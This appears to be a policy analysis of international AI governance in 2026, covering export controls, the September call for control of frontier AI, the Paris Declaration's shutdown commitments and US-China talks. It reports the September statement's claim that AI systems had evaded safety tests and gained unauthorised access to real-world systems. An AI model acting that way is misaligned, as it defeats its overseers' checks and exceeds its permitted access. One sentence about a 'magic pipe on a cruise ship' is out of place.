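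*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, objects to using chips as leverage. It argues that export controls have not effectively stopped AI from spreading and may erode the lead of the countries that impose them. Several Chinese technology companies that would gain from fewer controls contributed to the report. One of the report's two leaders, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, also co-wrote the certification proposal, which would allow export controls.

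The report proposes that states manage chips and computing power by consensus through a United Nations platform. The platform would publish regular reviews of whether countries keep their commitments, so that breaking one damages a country's reputation. The report also suggests joint procedures for suspending dangerous experiments and halting AI systems in an emergency. Nearly every state belongs to the UN, which would give the platform legitimacy, but the platform could withhold little from a state that ignored it.

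### A hiring service sold across borders

Suppose Larkfield, still in country B, starts screening job applicants for employers in country A, and its software rejects 40,000 of A's residents a year. Country A wants a competent person to review every rejection, but B requires no review. Each design would handle this differently.

| Design | What happens to the service | How someone could defeat it |
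|---|---|---|
| Certification of states | B fails its audit, and A bans all AI services from B | B passes a review law and doesn't enforce it |
| Peer review | B gets a bad grade, and Larkfield keeps its customers | B ignores the grade |
| Risk-based buffers | A risk score sets how much testing and review the software needs | Larkfield understates its autonomy or reach |
| Condition on market access | A's employers may use the service only with proper review | Reviewers approve each rejection in seconds |
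| Top-up charge | A's officials review the rejections and bill Larkfield €100,000 | Larkfield ranks applicants 900th instead of rejecting them |
| Control of chips and cloud | Nothing, because the software needs too little computing to attract attention | No evasion needed |

For applicants in country A, the condition on market access is the best starting point. Country A can adopt it alone, and the employers it would fine are within its borders. It could also use the top-up charge where an employer has no reviewers of its own, provided the law treated a hopelessly low ranking as a rejection.

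Neither measure helps applicants in country B. Larkfield could run two versions of its service, with reviewers for employers in A and without them for employers in B. Certification could change B's own law, but A would have to give up every AI service from B to make the threat believable. If B's companies also supplied A's hospitals and banks, A's government would probably hesitate to do that over job applications.

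## Would the states that lead in AI accept a minimum standard?

As of December 2026, neither the United States nor China has offered to accept a binding minimum standard for AI oversight. President Trump rejects international control of AI outright. China's leaders say that AI must stay under human control, but China did not join the 20 countries that asked the UN in September to explore creating an institution to check it. The two governments have agreed to discuss the risks, which may matter more than their absence from other countries' declarations. Canada, the EU and a group of smaller countries are trying to build something without them.

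### Twenty countries ask for an institution

On 21 September 2026, as the UN General Assembly gathered in New York, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission issued a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (Office of the President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They warned that AI systems had recently evaded safety tests and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, and they insisted that AI stay under "human direction, oversight and control".

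The signatories want companies to test models before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI passes agreed levels of capability.

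The word "explore" commits nobody to anything, and the statement does not mention penalties. The statement also applies only to frontier models, so the proposed institution would not cover the software that Larkfield uses to refuse insurance claims.

The signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and Türkiye. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among those that had not signed by 22 September. Other leaders can still sign the statement.

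Trump addressed the General Assembly the next day, though some reports put the statement and the speech on the same day. He said the United States totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, and that the Justice Department would watch the technology closely, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, had called for regulation in the same debate.

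### What the United States objects to

Trump's speech was consistent with his administration's earlier policy. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration complained that many international bodies had promoted burdensome rules or let Chinese companies influence standards. The United States had signed the Council of Europe's AI Convention in September 2024, but under President Biden.

Trump seems to object to foreign control of American AI companies more than to control itself. In September he called the existential threat from AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only safeguard needed was a "high IQ" president. But Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, notes that Trump claimed in the same post to have tremendous criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. His administration had also stalled the release of one of Anthropic's models.

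An agreement that left enforcement to each government, as the Basel accords do, would answer part of this objection, but probably not all of it. National authorities also enforce the global minimum tax and would have enforced the carbon price on shipping, yet the US government threatened retaliation over both.

Some of the largest American AI companies want more international cooperation than their government does. On 23 September Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed a high-level meeting of the UN Security Council. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Altman asked for common standards for measuring models' capabilities and risks. Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed systems that would let states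 verify compliance.

Both companies have a commercial interest in rules that also bind their rivals, but that doesn't make the proposals wrong. In the 1980s, American banks similarly wanted their Japanese rivals to face capital rules like their own. If Congress passed strict AI rules, American developers might likewise press their government to seek an international minimum.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that the EU has since renewed its push for a global pact. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw an opening in working with Congress but said it would take time. Congress could create a domestic reason to want a minimum standard, but only the president can negotiate for the United States, and a formal treaty needs the consent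 of two-thirds of the Senate.

### What China has proposed

On his visit to Washington in September, President Xi Jinping said that AI must develop under human control (*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026)). China's government had taken the same position in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, where it also opposed "exclusive groups" that keep other countries from developing AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which the government suggested basing in Shanghai. The proposal particularly emphasized helping developing countries get access to AI.

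China might find some minimum standards easy to meet. Since 2023 it has required many companies that offer generative AI to the public to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the government. A rule that models must be tested before release would therefore require little change to Chinese law.

Enforcement by other states would be a bigger obstacle. Trager and colleagues propose a certification scheme that would let members refuse to sell AI chips to uncertified states. The Chinese government would see this as much like the American export controls it already opposes. Inspections of Chinese developers would be just as sensitive, especially if the inspectors came from rival countries.

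China's support for the principle of human control is only weak evidence that it would accept a minimum standard. In February 2025 it signed the Paris AI summit's declaration, which the United States and Britain refused to sign, but the declaration imposed no duties.

### What the two have agreed to discuss

At the Washington summit, the United States and China also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Their announcements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The talks are for exchanging views on risks and benefits. Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the summit as a whole brought no major breakthroughs.

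In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, set a more ambitious agenda for the dialogue, saying it would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to maintain human oversight (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026)). A week later the talks had not yet taken place, and officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

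A channel for reporting incidents is the easiest part to agree on. If a Chinese AI agent broke into American computers by accident, both governments would want to know quickly that it was not an attack. Neither government gains much by staying silent, so the channel can work without penalties. A shared rule on testing would be harder to sustain, because each side could gain by releasing its own models sooner.

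If they did agree on such a rule, other states might soon have to follow it. After American and British regulators agreed on a capital rule in 1987, foreign banks had little choice but to comply. The United States and China together have most of the world's leading AI developers and more than two-fifths of its economic output. But the American and British regulators trusted each other and wanted much the same thing, which is hardly true of Washington and Beijing.

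### Canada's Technology Stability Board

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has been urging other leaders to set up an international "technology stability" board to regulate AI. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed an AI safety organisation with G7 counterparts on 22 September (Karadeglija, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). When asked the next day whether Canada was leading the effort, Solomon spoke of working with partners and turned to domestic matters (The Canadian Press, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026). By 3 December he was more insistent, saying that something had to be set up very quickly because AI safety and cybersecurity were urgent (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026).

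The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. The G20 created the FSB in 2009, after the financial crisis. The FSB has no legal power over its members, but they promise to apply agreed standards and submit to peer review. Each year it publishes a list of the banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide, and those banks face the capital surcharge under Basel III.

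A technology board based on the FSB could list the most important AI developers in the same way and ask their governments to require more of them, such as outside tests and a working way to stop each model. Governments could create it quickly because it would not need a treaty. It would share the FSB's main limitation, which is that peer review can embarrass a government but not compel it. The FSB's members include both the United States and China, and a technology board without them would leave out some of the most important AI developers.

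Support so far comes partly from outside government. Uuk reports that three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell have asked EU leaders to back the board. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, says the EU is pursuing global rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker an agreement during the country's upcoming G20 presidency.

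The EU has more to gain from a common minimum than most, because its companies must already follow the AI Act and would like their competitors to face similar rules. But it has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, which may make other governments wonder how firmly it would hold to an international standard.

In November, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked governments to agree by late 2027 on a way of handling the dangers of AI that includes every country (Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026)). He can't require them to do it. A year might be enough for a voluntary framework, but even the Montreal Protocol, a fast treaty by most standards, took more than a year to enter into force after states agreed on it.

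With so many forums, governments can also choose the one with the weakest requirements. Smaller countries are making some practical progress by working in pairs. On 12 November Norway and Britain signed a non-binding letter of intent to explore joint work on testing models and on international oversight of advanced AI (Xinhua's *Norway, Britain agree to deepen AI cooperation* (2026)). Shared testing could help a country like Norway build the expertise it would need to enforce any minimum standard.

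### What the Paris Declaration commits its signatories to

On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris. The governments were Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and France's Mistral AI. The United States and China did not sign, nor did Google, Meta or any Chinese developer. The French presidency referred to the text as a "call" (Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026)), while the Dutch government published it as a declaration.

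The clearest commitment in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) is on shutdown. Developers of frontier models commit to "implement fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control", expressly including models in training and models that a company uses only in-house. The declaration goes further here than the AI Convention, which largely exempts research and development, at least for the companies that signed the declaration.

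This rule only requires developers to have the mechanism. The declaration doesn't specify who may trigger it, how fast it must work or when a company has to use it. A developer could comply with a switch that only its chief executive may use. The words "within their control" also exclude copies of open-weight models that other people run on their own computers. For those copies, developers only acknowledge the risk that users will remove safeguards.

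"Oversight" in the declaration mostly means that national authorities supervise companies. The signatories promise strict compliance with safety standards that those authorities set or recognise, along with independent evaluation. But each country decides its own standards. If Canada required six weeks of outside testing and Bahrain required one day, a developer could follow each country's rule and keep its promise in both. The declaration therefore doesn't set a minimum that would stop signatories from undercutting one another.

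It also provides no sanctions and no body to judge whether anyone has broken a promise. Several commitments are qualified. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate", and in line with what they already do. The parties will explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help.

The less dramatic commitments may be more useful. Signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository for them. Governments also promised confidential channels for employees who want to report serious risks. An engineer exposed a magic pipe on a cruise ship, and regulators may depend even more on employees to learn how a developer uses models it has not released.

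The table shows how far the various efforts overlap. The first column refers to the original signatories of the September statement.

| | September statement | Paris Declaration | Preferred route |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | No | National control and talks with China |
| China | No | No | Its proposed organisation and talks with the United States |
| EU | Commission signed | France, Finland and the Netherlands signed | G7, G20 and UN |
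| Canada | Yes | Yes | Technology Stability Board |
| Britain | No | Yes | Agreement through the G20 |
| Japan | No | Yes | Cooperation on testing and incidents, through the declaration |

### Reasons for a leading state to stay out

Rivalry is the hardest objection to answer. *Global Guardrails for Agentic AI* (Patrick, Singer and Velasco, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment event, starts from two obstacles to the UN's ambitions: the United States and China are competing to dominate AI, and most of the technology belongs to private companies in their own zero-sum contest.

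Suppose American developers are six months ahead of Chinese ones, and a rule would delay every new model by three months for outside testing. The American lead would shrink to three months if only the Americans obeyed the rule, but stay at six if both sides did. An American government that values the lead could therefore accept the rule, but only if it could tell whether China was complying. It would have good reason to refuse if it suspected secret training runs.

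One reply is to invest in verification, as Amodei proposed. Another is that the danger crosses borders. Yoshua Bengio, the AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Security Council meeting that individual countries can't contain the risks of frontier models. If an American model could cause a disaster in the United States, so could a Chinese one. Each government therefore has a reason to want the other to be careful, but it may not have a reason to be careful itself unless it also fears its own models.

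The argument from rivalry is much weaker for ordinary decisions about people. Requiring someone to review a rejected job application does not slow the training of a frontier model or help a foreign army. A state could refuse any limit on frontier development and still accept a minimum standard for hiring, credit and benefits. The September statement and the Paris Declaration make this harder to see because both concentrate on frontier models, where the security stakes are highest.

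A government might also worry about committing to a bad rule too early. The 1968 requirement that every vehicle have a driver was sensible for decades, then needed two amendments. AI changes faster than cars, and researchers still disagree about which kinds of oversight catch mistakes. This is a good argument against writing a review time or a staffing ratio into a treaty now, but a weaker one against requiring a way to halt a system or the reporting of serious incidents, since both should remain useful as models change. States could also put the details in an annex that they can amend by tacit acceptance, as they do in the shipping conventions.

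Poorer states have a different worry, which is that they would have to compete with richer countries for inspectors and technical experts, and that their companies might lose customers abroad if they could not afford the tests. The September statement recognises this by calling for countries in all regions to have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. Kenya and South Africa signed it, and Sierra Leone signed the Paris Declaration, so the concern has not deterred every African government. But unlike the Montreal Protocol, neither of the 2026 texts promises money.

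Human review might even suit a poorer country. A six-minute check costs Larkfield €2.50 when the reviewer earns €40,000 a year, but would cost 50 cents if the reviewer earned €8,000. A country with low wages and well-trained staff could therefore attract reviewing work under a strict minimum, instead of attracting AI companies by requiring no review. The staff would still need to understand the laws and languages of the people whose cases they reviewed.

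### Could the others go ahead alone?

The countries that signed at least one of the two texts, including the whole EU, produce roughly a third of the world's output. Counting every EU member is generous, because the Commission president's signature doesn't commit their governments. Output is also only a rough guide to the market for AI.

In the simple game with many small states, the tipping point is half the market, so a group with only a third would be too small. A strict state would score about 1.7 and a loose one 2, so members would gradually leave. To keep them, the group would have to raise the penalty for loose rules from 2 to more than 3.

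| Who takes part | Approximate share of world output | Strict state's score | Loose state's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The signatories and the EU | 1/3 | 1.7 | 2 |
| The same, with China | 1/2 | 2 | 2 |
| The same, with the United States | 7/12 | 2.2 | 2 |
| The same, with both | 3/4 | 2.5 | 2 |

On these figures, the group could pass the tipping point if the United States joined, but would only reach it if China alone did. The figures are too rough to be conclusive, but they suggest that the coalition has a realistic chance, though it is too small to rely on market access alone.

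A third of the world economy is still a great deal of business for an AI company to give up. If the coalition required outside testing before release, OpenAI or Google would probably comply to keep selling there, much as foreign companies already adapt to EU law. Members also don't need a majority of the market to enforce the standard for decisions about their own residents, because each can regulate the employers and offices that use the software.

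Companies might also respond by withholding their products. In 2024 Meta kept a new AI model out of the EU, citing the unpredictability of European regulation. If a coalition's members depend on American and Chinese models, its penalty could hurt their own hospitals and businesses as much as the developers. The coalition would be in a stronger position with good models of its own, which may be one reason France and Canada support companies such as Mistral and Cohere.

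The coalition does have unusual leverage because it could hurt any leading AI country by withholding chipmaking supplies. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japan supplies other essential equipment and materials. But ASML's machines contain American parts, which gives the US government a say in where they go, and both the Netherlands and Japan rely on American military protection. The two countries are therefore very unlikely to withhold these supplies from the United States over the oversight of AI.
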